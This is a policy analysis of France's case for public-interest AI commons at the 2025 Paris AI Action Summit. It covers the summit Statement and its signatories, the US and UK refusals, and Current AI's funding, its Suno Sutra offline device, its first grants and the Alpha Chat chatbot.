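# France's case for public-interest AI commons at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

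## Why did France make public-interest AI a goal of the Paris summit?

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Heads of state and government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups attended. Months beforehand, French officials had said they intended the summit's main result to be a large initiative for "public-interest AI", meaning data, models and tools that people develop to meet social needs and not mainly for profit. Much of the initiative was to consist of AI commons, which are datasets, open models and audit tools that many parties may reuse and help maintain. An open model here is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and reuse, whether or not its makers also publish the training data.

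The Paris summit was the third in a series. *AI Action Summit* (2025), from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, presented it as building on the meetings at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and in Seoul (May 2024). Those meetings had focused on safety, especially the risks from the most capable models, and had produced mainly voluntary commitments. According to Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, open-source AI had been treated as a risk at Bletchley Park. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI and welcomed the change in Paris. France kept safety on the programme under the heading of trust and added four other themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

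The French case had three main spokespeople. Emmanuel Macron, president since 2017, had launched a national AI strategy in 2018. He chose as his special envoy for the summit Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. She had co-chaired a government commission with the economist Philippe Aghion. CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* records that the commission's 25 proposals reached Macron on 13 March 2024. The commission also called for an international fund for AI in the public interest, so the idea predates the summit's working groups. Martin Tisné, the envoy for the public-interest theme, describes himself in Tisné (2025) as chief executive of AI Collaborative, which later helped finance Current AI, the funding body launched at the summit.

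### What a commons is, and why one might be missing

The French state was already using a definition of digital commons. France 2030, the government's investment plan, had run a call for such projects in generative AI, and Cap Digital's *Appel à projets "Communs numériques pour l'intelligence artificielle générative"* sets two conditions for them. One party's use of the resource must not limit anyone else's (economists call this non-rival), and nobody may preserve the resource by reserving it for a closed group. For example, if transcribed recordings in a regional language were under an open licence, a university in Rennes and a start-up in Dakar could both train on them at the same time, and either could correct the transcripts for the other.

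A free product differs from a commons because the company that offers it can start charging, change the terms or withdraw it, and users of a free chatbot can neither inspect the model nor repair it. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told a parliamentary hearing on 5 February 2025 that Google had kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed in order to control its use, and had released another, Gemma, openly (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). Gemma is closer to a commons, but Google alone decides whether to release another open model. Ten governments, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, made much the same complaint in *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), which they endorsed during the summit. They wrote that openness in AI depends largely on a few actors' decisions to open their models in part.

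It is fairly clear why the market would not supply open datasets by itself. Whoever collects, cleans and licenses a good dataset pays the whole cost but cannot charge for it once it is open, while a firm that keeps the same data to itself has an advantage over its rivals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Data for Public Interest AI* lists the resources needed among the obstacles to producing more open data. The companies best placed to build audit tools have little reason to fund open ones, since anyone could then use them to examine those companies' products. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025) traces ROOST, a project for open safety tools that began at the Paris summit, to a conversation at an earlier summit about the lack of reliable ones. The argument is weaker for models, because firms do release them, sometimes very good ones, to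 win users or undercut a competitor. The concern is whether they will continue to do so.

The Open Source Initiative supports openness, but its *A data pathway to building public AI* warns that shared data mostly benefits large commercial players, who already have the means to exploit it, unless public or open-source developers are its main users. Restricting access heavily instead would lose much of the public value. A data commons on its own could therefore strengthen the companies that France wanted to make others less dependent on.

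### The argument from the Élysée

The Élysée, the office of the French president, gave its fullest explanation in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, issued for the week of 6 to 11 February. The Élysée predicted that if AI kept developing as it was, inequality would grow between those who control the technology and those who only use it. Progress would stay with a few private companies, reducing the variety of developers and leaving most countries without leverage over something they depend on, which the Élysée described as a threat to their sovereignty. Societies would also miss chances to solve problems such as cancer, because public-interest projects are fragmented and data are scarce.

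A new global platform, an incubator for public-interest AI, was meant to address all three problems. It would develop "common goods" in data, open models and citizen participation that any state or organisation could reuse. In the kit, the Élysée also mentions structured datasets, open-source tools and training for future specialists, and says that both public and private money should support the project. It reports strong demand from emerging and developing countries, which wanted access to AI services and more skills of their own without giving up their strategic independence.

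The remedy fits some of these problems better than others. Pooling data and projects directly addresses scarcity and fragmentation. It reduces inequality only where people are able to use the shared resources, which is presumably why training is on the list. Concentration is harder to address because the large firms may use the commons too, and the Élysée did not say how much shared material would be needed to weaken their dominance.

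The French plans are inconsistent about computing power, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. In the Inquirer's *Summit on AI*, written before the meeting, Marie Fontanel, France's ambassador to the Philippines, put it first among the resources to be shared, but the Élysée's list of common goods omits it. In the *Paris Charter*, the ten governments promised "structured access" to it but argued that good data with proper governance, more than computing power, was the main bottleneck. This inconsistency may be partly because computing power cannot be a commons in Cap Digital's sense. Only one laboratory can use a given hour of processor time, so somebody has to pay for it and ration it.

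Whether data is the bottleneck depends on the model being built. The governments had in mind smaller models, designed for particular communities and needing comparatively little data and computation. Their claim is plausible for a health assistant in a language with few written texts, but much less so for a general model meant to compete with the leaders. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Tabaka told the deputies that a company developing models had to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, notably to pay for computation.

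The plan was also less open than the word "commons" suggests. The Élysée foresaw "open access or controlled access depending on resources". The kit's example is cancer, and no hospital could responsibly put its patients' files on a public server. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Toward public interest AI* likewise accepts that privacy can rule out full openness. But with controlled access, someone must decide which researchers or companies may use the data and on what terms. Under Cap Digital's definition, a dataset reserved for approved users would not be a commons. It might still be in the public interest, and the lack of a strict definition of that phrase helped the French by letting them put medical data and open software into one programme.

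According to the AI Action Summit kit, a contact group of more than 200 people had met three times since June 2024 to prepare the public-interest theme, and all five contact groups together had over 700 participants. The organisers also chose about 50 projects from around the world to show at the summit, all of them existing uses of AI that addressed the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They found these through a call for projects run by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that convenes governments and other actors on global problems. The projects showed that people were already doing public-interest work with AI, and perhaps that this work was scattered, but displaying them did not create a shared dataset.

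### What Bouverot and Macron wanted from it

In Washington in July 2024, Bouverot presented the initiative as a change in the purpose of these summits. She said in the Washington AI Network's *Episode 25* (2024), a podcast interview, that the two earlier summits had done well at bringing people together, but that at some point governments had to move from voluntary commitments to "concrete actions". Public-interest AI was to be the main deliverable. She wanted to be able to tell people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the less advanced parts of Europe that they could take part and would get help with computing power, data and practical training. She said she heard this message wherever she travelled.

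The word "safety" had been dropped from the summit's title partly for the same reason. Bouverot thought it drew attention to risks and kept people from being "on the front foot". She still wanted models to be tested, and argued that the results should be public except where they touched on national security, because countries without their own testing institute could not follow what was going on. She was in effect arguing for audits as a shared resource, though she did not use that term.

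Her emphasis was different when she addressed the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she told deputies that the summit had a "clear" economic aim, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She said France would rely on open source and its own talent to compete with the United States and China. She described a "third way" of open-source models that would be smaller, focused on specific uses and less energy-intensive. She also said a foundation for public-interest AI would support databases and open-source tools "for innovation".

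Bouverot's best evidence was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry a few weeks before. She thought it showed that open source offers newcomers a more competitive and economical route, one that the French developers Mistral and Kyutai had already chosen. She added that DeepSeek could give slanted answers to certain political questions, and that the goal was to develop French and then European solutions. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, pointed out that DeepSeek was not purely open source, since it had not published all its data. The two appearances differed partly because of their audiences, as French deputies wanted to know what France would gain. But a model that serves as a shared resource for everybody could just as well come from Nairobi or Bangalore, so Bouverot's preference for a French one needed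 a separate justification.

Macron also made both arguments, on successive days. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), his speech closing the first day of the summit, he told investors and entrepreneurs to choose Europe and France for AI, celebrated €109 billion of promised investment, and urged European companies to buy European. He left the question of how to protect the public interest, among other matters, for the next day's session with heads of state and government. At that session, on 11 February, he said "We do not want any subjugation" and asked for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet" (The Express Tribune, *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations*, 2025).

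### A shared resource and a national industry

These two projects help each other up to a point. France had no company as large as the American leaders, so it stood to gain if basic components became cheap and common. Odrozek (2025) describes French and German investment in open-source AI as a "strategic counterweight to proprietary models". Mistral had built its name on open models, and Hugging Face, the platform where much of the world's open AI is shared, had French founders. The state had already tried combining the two projects at home. In the AI Action Summit kit, the Élysée lists digital commons for generative AI among its measures to support start-ups, with the aim of boosting "the development of the sector in France". A later France 2030 call, *Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), is presented as a continuation of that programme and ties AI to the nation's technological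 and economic sovereignty.

The two projects differ in who is supposed to benefit. If a Moroccan ministry switches from renting an American model to renting a French one from Mistral, Mistral gains a customer, but Morocco becomes independent only if it can run the model itself, adapt it and change providers without anyone's permission. Similarly, from the point of view of industrial policy, public money spent on a dataset that firms in every country may use partly subsidizes competitors.

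*L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a memo the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote three months after the summit, describes Current AI as open to the whole world and dedicated to making AI accessible to all. The same memo explains the ministry's "economic diplomacy", whose priorities include promoting French expertise abroad and forging standards favourable to French companies. It is proper for a foreign ministry to help its exporters, but a partner government that France invites to help write common rules has reason to ask which of these policies it is dealing with. The technology newsletter Cafétech had already written, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, that the summit, officially about the public interest, had looked more like a vast exercise in promoting France.

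A year later, at the follow-up summit in India, Macron tried to reconcile the two by appealing to sovereignty. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said France and India had launched Current AI for "sustainable and sovereign AI access", and that no country had to be only a market where foreign companies sell models and collect citizens' data. In the same speech, he also praised Mistral's valuation and its expansion abroad. A country where French companies sell AI could fairly apply the same principle to them.

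## What does the Statement say, and which countries signed it?

France wanted governments to sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Élysée published on 11 February, the summit's second day. It is a political text with six numbered paragraphs and no legal force. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to the member states' representatives, records that the European Commission had described the Statement in advance as a "non-binding instrument".

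### The six paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the signatories say they have set priorities and begun actions to serve the public interest and bridge digital divides, or gaps in access to technology. They base these actions on science, "solutions" and policy standards. The solutions include open models, on the condition that they are "in compliance with countries frameworks". In the Élysée's French translation, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the models must respect "les cadres nationaux", or national frameworks, so the phrase appears to put each state's own rules first. A government that makes developers get a licence before they release a model could sign without changing its law, as could a government whose companies release no models.

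The second paragraph is about keeping a variety of AI developers and helping developing countries build up their own abilities. The word "open" appears again in the third, where the signatories' priorities include making AI itself open. The French translator wrote "ouverte à tous" (open to all), which is about access. A company could provide that by selling a closed chatbot everywhere, so the Statement does less for open models than a quick reading suggests.

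The other priorities are wider access, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work and growth, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories mostly commit to further study on energy and jobs. They welcome an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, and they recognise a need for a network of observatories on the job market. In the fourth paragraph, on governance, they reaffirm the global dialogue on AI governance and the independent scientific panel from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted. The fifth paragraph covers safety in three sentences. The signatories praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments companies and governments made there, and say they will keep addressing the risks to information integrity. The sixth paragraph lists upcoming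 meetings.

A footnote to the Statement's title excludes military uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

The Statement uses the term "digital public goods", meaning openly available digital resources that serve development aims. It never uses the word "commons", and the French translation doesn't use the equivalent. The two ideas largely overlap, but a ministry that publishes a dataset and keeps sole control over corrections still produces a digital public good, whereas a commons would also let outsiders help maintain the dataset. The closest the Statement comes to this is a promise to "co-create a trustworthy AI ecosystem" in the interest "of all, for all and by all", which is more a slogan than a rule about who may edit shared resources.

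### Nine founding members

The third paragraph introduces the Platform as the first of the actions meant to deliver the priorities: "Founding members have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The Platform is meant to support existing public and private projects, make them less fragmented and address digital divides. The initiative will support digital public goods, technical assistance and capacity building (in practice, expert help and training) in data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, compute, talent, financing and collaboration.

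The list is broad and includes computing power, but the signatories do not say who would pay for the processors. It also includes financing, but gives no amount. The passage sets no deadline and names no organisation to run the Platform, and the Statement does not mention Current AI. An official in Senegal, one of the signatories, could not have learned from the Statement where to apply for help with a speech dataset.

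In the passages on energy and jobs, the signatories write as "we" ("we have discussed", "we recognise"), but the passage on the Platform refers to "founding members". A footnote lists these as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The other signatories were in effect welcoming something these nine governments had done. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates most signatories' role by describing them all as agreeing to launch the Platform.

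Italy treated signing the Statement and joining the Platform as separate decisions. On 6 February, EU governments voted unanimously to let the Commission endorse the Statement on the Union's behalf. Italy attached a declaration to its vote, which the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reproduces. It reserved the right to decide later whether to join the Platform, because there were "not enough details about it available to date". Italy had seen the drafts, and the Platform's announcement was four days away. It then signed the Statement but did not become a founder of the Platform.

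The group of founders later grew from nine to ten governments, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, which counted those that had signed a charter in support of Current AI. They included Germany, Chile, India and Nigeria. Signing did not mean that a government had contributed money. Five of the original nine founders are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, which supports France's claim that the idea appealed beyond Europe. Only four of the 27 EU member states were founders, although all 27 signed the Statement.

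### What changed after the draft

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft sent to EU governments on 7 February, shows that the negotiators changed little at the end. The passage on the Platform is identical in the draft and the final text. The draft already said that founding members "have launched" the Platform, but it did not name them. The footnote naming the nine countries came later, as did the number of countries taking part in the summit, which the draft gave as "XX".

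One sentence on governance did change. In the draft, the signatories wrote that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they "take notes of efforts and discussions" in the international forums that examine the subject. This is weaker because the signatories no longer claim to have worked on something together, and diplomats who take note of something acknowledge that it exists without committing to anything about it. EU governments had voted before this change, on a text that still included the mapping.

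*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes how a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months to draw up a "cartography" of the field. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French one, chaired the group and issued this account in their own names. The signatories of the main Statement no longer claimed the mapping as their work.

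### Why the counts differ

News reports put the number of signatories between 57 and 64, except for one that gave a much higher number. Most of the differences arose because the Élysée's lists changed and reporters differed on what to count as a country.

The first list has 73 lines. Of these, 58 name countries, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57 different countries, including the Vatican. The other 15 lines name bodies including the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission, a European consumer organisation, the university Sciences Po and the company Hugging Face. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) reported "58 countries and 15 institutions", which matches the list if Estonia is counted twice.

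The French translation, also dated 11 February, puts the list under a new heading, "signatory countries". Estonia now appears only once and Cambodia has been added, so the list does contain 58 countries. The OECD, Hugging Face and most of the other bodies have been removed, leaving only the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. The Canadian prime minister's office published the same 60 names in its copy, AI Action Summit (2025). This version explains the figures in most of the early coverage. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counts only the countries. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reports 60 signatories "so far". The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* lists the Vatican separately, giving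 57 countries plus the Vatican and the two unions.

By 12 February the number had risen to 61, a figure that AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed to the Élysée. A later list also has 61 countries, again with the European Union and the African Union Commission. It adds Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Moldova, and no longer includes South Africa, the United Arab Emirates or the Vatican. The Vatican's position is unclear, because HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including the Vatican. That total would match the 61 countries plus the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

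Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* is the outlier, reporting that around a hundred countries joined the call. That is close to the number of countries that the Statement's first line says participants came from. Many of those participants were researchers, executives or campaigners, who could not sign for a state.

The Statement had far more signatories than its predecessors, whichever list one uses. According to CSIS, 29 parties signed at Bletchley Park and 11 in Seoul, most of them Western. France had set out to bring in countries that the earlier summits had left out, and by this measure it succeeded. It may have needed a loosely worded text to get them all to sign.

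### The American and British refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom were not on any of the lists. Agence Europe noted that the American government gave no official reason. The closest thing to one is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that the United States wanted international rules that would foster the technology, not strangle it. He also criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology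 companies.

This objection only loosely matches the Statement's text. The signatories did not agree to regulate anything, and Vance might have shared their aim of avoiding market concentration, since he complained that restrictions on AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. He could reasonably have disliked the direction of the fourth paragraph, which supports a UN dialogue on governance. The reasons that reached the press indirectly match the text better. CSIS reports that the Americans were unhappy with the Statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment, the last two of which are also themes of its title.

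Britain explained its reasons for not signing several times, in nearly the same words. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street's spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. He denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US", though the regulatory news service MLex mentions speculation that it was. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with".

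In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 26 February, science minister Vallance (2025) repeated the two objections and added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration. In a House of Lords exchange on 29 April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with the details. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from Lord Effingham by letter, again giving the two objections without pointing to a specific sentence. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which is some evidence against the theory that Britain was copying the Americans, who reportedly disliked the environmental language.

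Britain's complaint about governance is fair. In the fourth paragraph, the signatories say little more than that they favour dialogue and want to avoid duplication, and the late change from mapping to taking note made the text vaguer. The complaint about security is harder to judge. The Statement covers only civil uses, but so did the texts from the earlier summits, including the one Britain hosted. However, a civilian model that helps someone attack a power grid is a national security problem, and the signatories did not discuss such cases.

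Neither government's stated reasons for not signing concern the Platform, nor do the American reasons that CSIS reports. France had put its plan for shared AI resources into a declaration that also covered labour, energy, human rights and the UN, and it lost two important signatures over the other parts. The missing signatures did limited practical damage to the Platform, and the ones France got helped it little, because the Statement did not require signatories to contribute or prevent non-signatories from contributing.

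### China's signature and the French response

China signed, which surprised some observers, according to Hallam's (2025) report for the German broadcaster DW, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. By signing, China gave political support to AI that is "human rights based" and transparent, to avoiding market concentration, and to the UN dialogue and panel. It was not a founding member of the Platform. Signing did not require China to pay for anything or to have any Chinese company publish a model, and it could keep its own controls on AI because open models need only comply with national frameworks. DeepSeek had already made its model freely available in January, before the Statement. China also benefited slightly from the sixth paragraph, which lists the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai, among the meetings that will follow up on the commitments.

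In his speech, Vance warned against working with "authoritarian regimes", while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. As quoted in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, he reminded the audience of a Silicon Valley saying, "if you aren’t paying for the product: you are the product." The warning applies to a free service that runs on the supplier's computers and collects its users' data, but less to an open model that a ministry runs on its own machines. Macron had taken the opposite position the day before, saying he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China, Worldcrunch reports.

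The French did not turn the refusals into a public dispute. In his closing address, Macron said that he too favoured cutting red tape, but that without some regulation people would reject AI as unreliable. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said. Vance had already left, according to Hallam. Agence Europe quotes Macron calling for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and prevent the use of AI for mass control. He was replying to Vance's argument about regulation and did not address Britain's argument about vagueness. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that afternoon that the Élysée had said more countries might still sign. Several did, but in July Britain was still explaining why it had not.

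## What is the public-interest AI platform, and what has it delivered?

Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, took up the work that the Statement had assigned to the Platform. The Statement does not name Current AI, and Current AI's launch release, issued the same day, does not mention the Platform. The best evidence for the link is the French foreign ministry's later count of ten founding governments, which it based on signatures to Current AI's charter. The count does not explicitly identify Current AI as the Platform, but the two lists of countries are also nearly the same, so it seems safe to treat Current AI and the Platform as one project.

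### Partners and governance

*Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Current AI's launch release, presented the organisation as a $400 million investment by the French government, AI Collaborative, "other leading governments", philanthropies and companies. It would work on data, openness and accountability through wider access to local datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education; open standards and tools that people can adapt; and better ways to audit AI systems and involve the public. Macron went further in the release, saying that Current AI would give "a large number of partners" access to data, infrastructure and computing power.

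The core partners are the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, the software company Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The nine country partners in the release are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Statement lists all of these except Switzerland as founding members, and also lists India. Together the two lists contain ten countries, which matches the ministry's count. India's absence from the release is odd, since it co-chaired the summit and Macron later said that it had launched Current AI with France.

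France is the only government whose contribution has a published figure. Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* (2025) reported that the $400 million would come partly from governments including France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. In its release, Current AI wrote only that the last four were among eight governments that had "committed to supporting the partnership", which could mean signing a charter or lending experts. Some of the eight may have promised money, since the release mentions other governments investing, but it gives no names or amounts.

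Business leaders including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman backed the launch, though they were not necessarily donors. Fortune (2025) reported that their open letter called for public datasets and for incentives to develop small AI models.

Martin Tisné, who founded and chairs Current AI, also helped to shape the government's aims as a French envoy and leads AI Collaborative, one of the funders. Combining these roles probably made the launch quicker, but it makes outside control of Current AI's spending more important, and Current AI did not explain in the release how funders and partner countries would share decisions. According to Computer Weekly, Tisné wanted a financial vehicle that would provide "a North Star for public financing", so he hoped it would also guide how other public money is spent.

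The organisation was slow to find a permanent head. On 16 July 2025, five months after the launch, Current AI (2025) announced on Bluesky that it was looking for its first chief executive. Ayah Bdeir, a Lebanese engineer who had founded the educational hardware company littleBits and run Mozilla's AI strategy, took the job in January 2026. Current AI had announced a closer partnership with Morocco in July 2025, at a national AI conference in Rabat. It presented its first product and made its first grants after Bdeir arrived.

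### How much money has Current AI received and spent?

The commitments to Current AI are much better documented than its disbursements. The partners announced $400 million at the launch, and the MacArthur Foundation wrote that they aimed to raise "a total of $2.5 billion" over five years, so the initial $400 million is 16% of the target.

The total has hardly moved in public since then. In July 2025 Current AI put its backing at over $400 million. A year later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that commitments "now top $400m", which left about $2.1 billion to find by early 2030. Donors do not give in equal yearly instalments, and some may have been waiting for a chief executive and a product. Still, it is easy to mistake the target for money in hand, especially when a partner writes, as in EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s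 new chatbot*, that Current AI "is mobilizing $2.5 billion". (EPFL is the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.)

The Next Web puts the French share at €100 million, roughly a quarter of the commitments. Other reports put it at $100 million. Current AI's launch release gives only the combined total, so it doesn't show which figure is correct.

It is also unclear how much of its share France has paid. The Next Web's reporter wrote that the government "seeded" Current AI with the €100 million, and Kahn (2025) wrote in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that the partners were joining to "endow" it. Both words suggest that the money was there from the start, but neither journalist gives a date or an amount for any payment. French state budgets list the money the government may commit separately from the money it may pay out in a given year, so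 a budget document could show how much of the promised money had been paid. Without one, the €100 million is best read as a commitment.

The only disbursement with a published figure is the first round of grants, in June 2026, when Current AI awarded $3.2 million to four organisations. That is 0.8% of the $400 million committed. Current AI's total spending also includes staff and product development, but those costs are not public. Even if the partners had planned to spread the $400 million evenly over five years, more than $100 million would have been due by then. Current AI would have needed very large other expenses to have spent close to that amount.

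### An offline device for Indian languages

Current AI's first product was a handheld device called Suno Sutra, which runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI and its partner Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, demonstrated a prototype in Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit that followed the one in Paris, according to Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone*.

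The demonstration showed an application for people with impaired vision. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), the user takes a picture and asks a question about it aloud, for instance in Hindi. One model turns the speech into text and another translates the text into English. A language model then answers the question using the picture, and the device translates the answer back into Hindi and reads it out. To fit the models onto a small Nvidia processor, Bhashini's engineers stored their numbers at lower precision, a technique called quantisation that usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Bhashini's general manager said that the models had lost no accuracy here. On stage the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar, an encouraging result, but too limited to show how well it works across 22 languages.

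The step through English matters because Current AI wants to preserve cultures as well as languages. Bouverot told the same audience that she did not want to be "transported to Silicon Valley" whenever she used AI on her phone. A farmer who speaks only Hindi benefits greatly from being able to ask a question, but the answer comes from a model working in English and may reflect that model's assumptions about crops, food or law.

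India's Bhashini project did most of the linguistic work. It had been building its models since 2023, sending translators to create texts where little digital material existed, and by February 2026 it was handling about 15 million requests a day. Current AI's engineers helped put the models into a portable device, which Bdeir said took five or six weeks. The device is a fair example of what the Élysée's press kit promised, since it made an existing public project usable in a new way. The figure of 22 languages is therefore a poor measure of what Current AI's own money has achieved.

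The device is still some way from reaching its intended users. Bhashini and Current AI have since opened a competition in which 20 teams receive developer kits, with prizes of up to 8 million rupees, Asianet Newsable reports. The organisers want applications for farming, health and schools, as well as ways to make the device smaller and more efficient. Winners may get to deploy their work with government departments.

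### The first grants and an open chatbot

The four organisations that received grants work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web, their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. These fit the three areas of work announced in Paris quite well. Healthcare, the first field on Current AI's list at the launch and the Élysée's main example, is not among the projects The Next Web describes.

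In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each supplying a part such as the model, safety tools or computing power. It is the first result of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. The project has since introduced a second version, presented in *Make AI Yours*.

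Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a language model developed by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. EPFL reports that Current AI chose Apertus after an evaluation that considered open models' data sources, openness, governance and language coverage. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations. Users can see how much time and energy they have used, watch which tools the system calls on, and delete all their data with one click. A company that earns money from its users' attention or data has little reason to offer some of these features, so a non-profit may add something by offering them, even without the most capable model.

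Current AI's first chatbot uses Apertus, a Swiss model, even though the heads of two French developers, Mistral and Kyutai, publicly backed the organisation at its launch. This is some evidence that Current AI has not acted as a sales channel for French companies, despite the French hope of promoting a national industry. Current AI also relies heavily on public work done elsewhere, since India provided the languages for its device and Switzerland the model for its chatbot.

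Current AI has also signed an agreement with the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had supported it since the launch. They have not yet delivered a product, but they plan to build a shared open "stack" (all the layers of technology an AI service needs) for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that the big models neglect.

### Does the small scale matter?

Bdeir disputes that $3.2 million is too little to matter. According to The Next Web, she answered in July 2026 that "scale is not always the measure" and called judging projects by scale "the Big Tech paradigm".

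She has a point about datasets. The four grants average $800,000, which could pay for a lot of recording and transcription in a language with few written texts. A small collection that its speakers trust may also be more useful to them than a large one scraped from the web. But if one average grant had to cover 50 African languages, each would get only $16,000.

Her answer is harder to reconcile with what Current AI set out to do. In the launch release, it promised "large-scale initiatives", and Macron said it could "change the world of AI". Bdeir herself had argued for scale in Delhi five months earlier, saying that the dominant companies operate at such a level of money and ambition that "if we don't match it, we don't really have a chance", according to Digital Watch's transcript. She also describes Current AI's goal as a "public option" that anyone can use for free, like the World Wide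 Web. Every chatbot answer uses computing power, so a free service for millions of people would be expensive to run.

The comparison with the web does suggest a better defence. The web spread because anyone could set up a server without asking its inventors, who did not have to pay for each new site. If ministries, universities and companies run Current AI's designs at their own expense, a small budget could support wide use. The measure of success would then be how many others adopt the designs, and the Indian competition is an early test of that. But large companies also give models away to win market share, as The Next Web points out. A ministry that wants a free model to run on its own machines already has several to choose from, so Current AI has to offer something more, such as published training data or better coverage of a neglected language.

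### How far are the results commons?

Anyone who wants to reuse these products needs to know their licences. Anyone may use, change and share software that meets the usual definition of open source, even for profit. The Next Web describes both Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat as open source but does not name a licence for either. The website Sarkari Forms reported that Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the device's full designs and building instructions on GitHub. Builders would need those files and the right to copy the language models that run on the device.

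Apertus has the strongest claim to be a commons. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told EPFL that it includes the data, training pipeline and methodology, and that anyone can build on it "without asking permission". Current AI built its chatbot on Apertus this way, and EPFL does not operate the chatbot or manage its users' data.

Alpha Chat is a more mixed case. Its website carries AI Potluck's slogan, *AI built and owned by the public*, but Current AI and its partners operate the service and could withdraw it, as a company can withdraw a free product. If the code is under an open licence, anyone with enough computing power could restart the service. Ten organisations assembled the chatbot in seven weeks, but the accounts of the launch do not say who will fix its faults and update its safety tools after the 12-month project ends.

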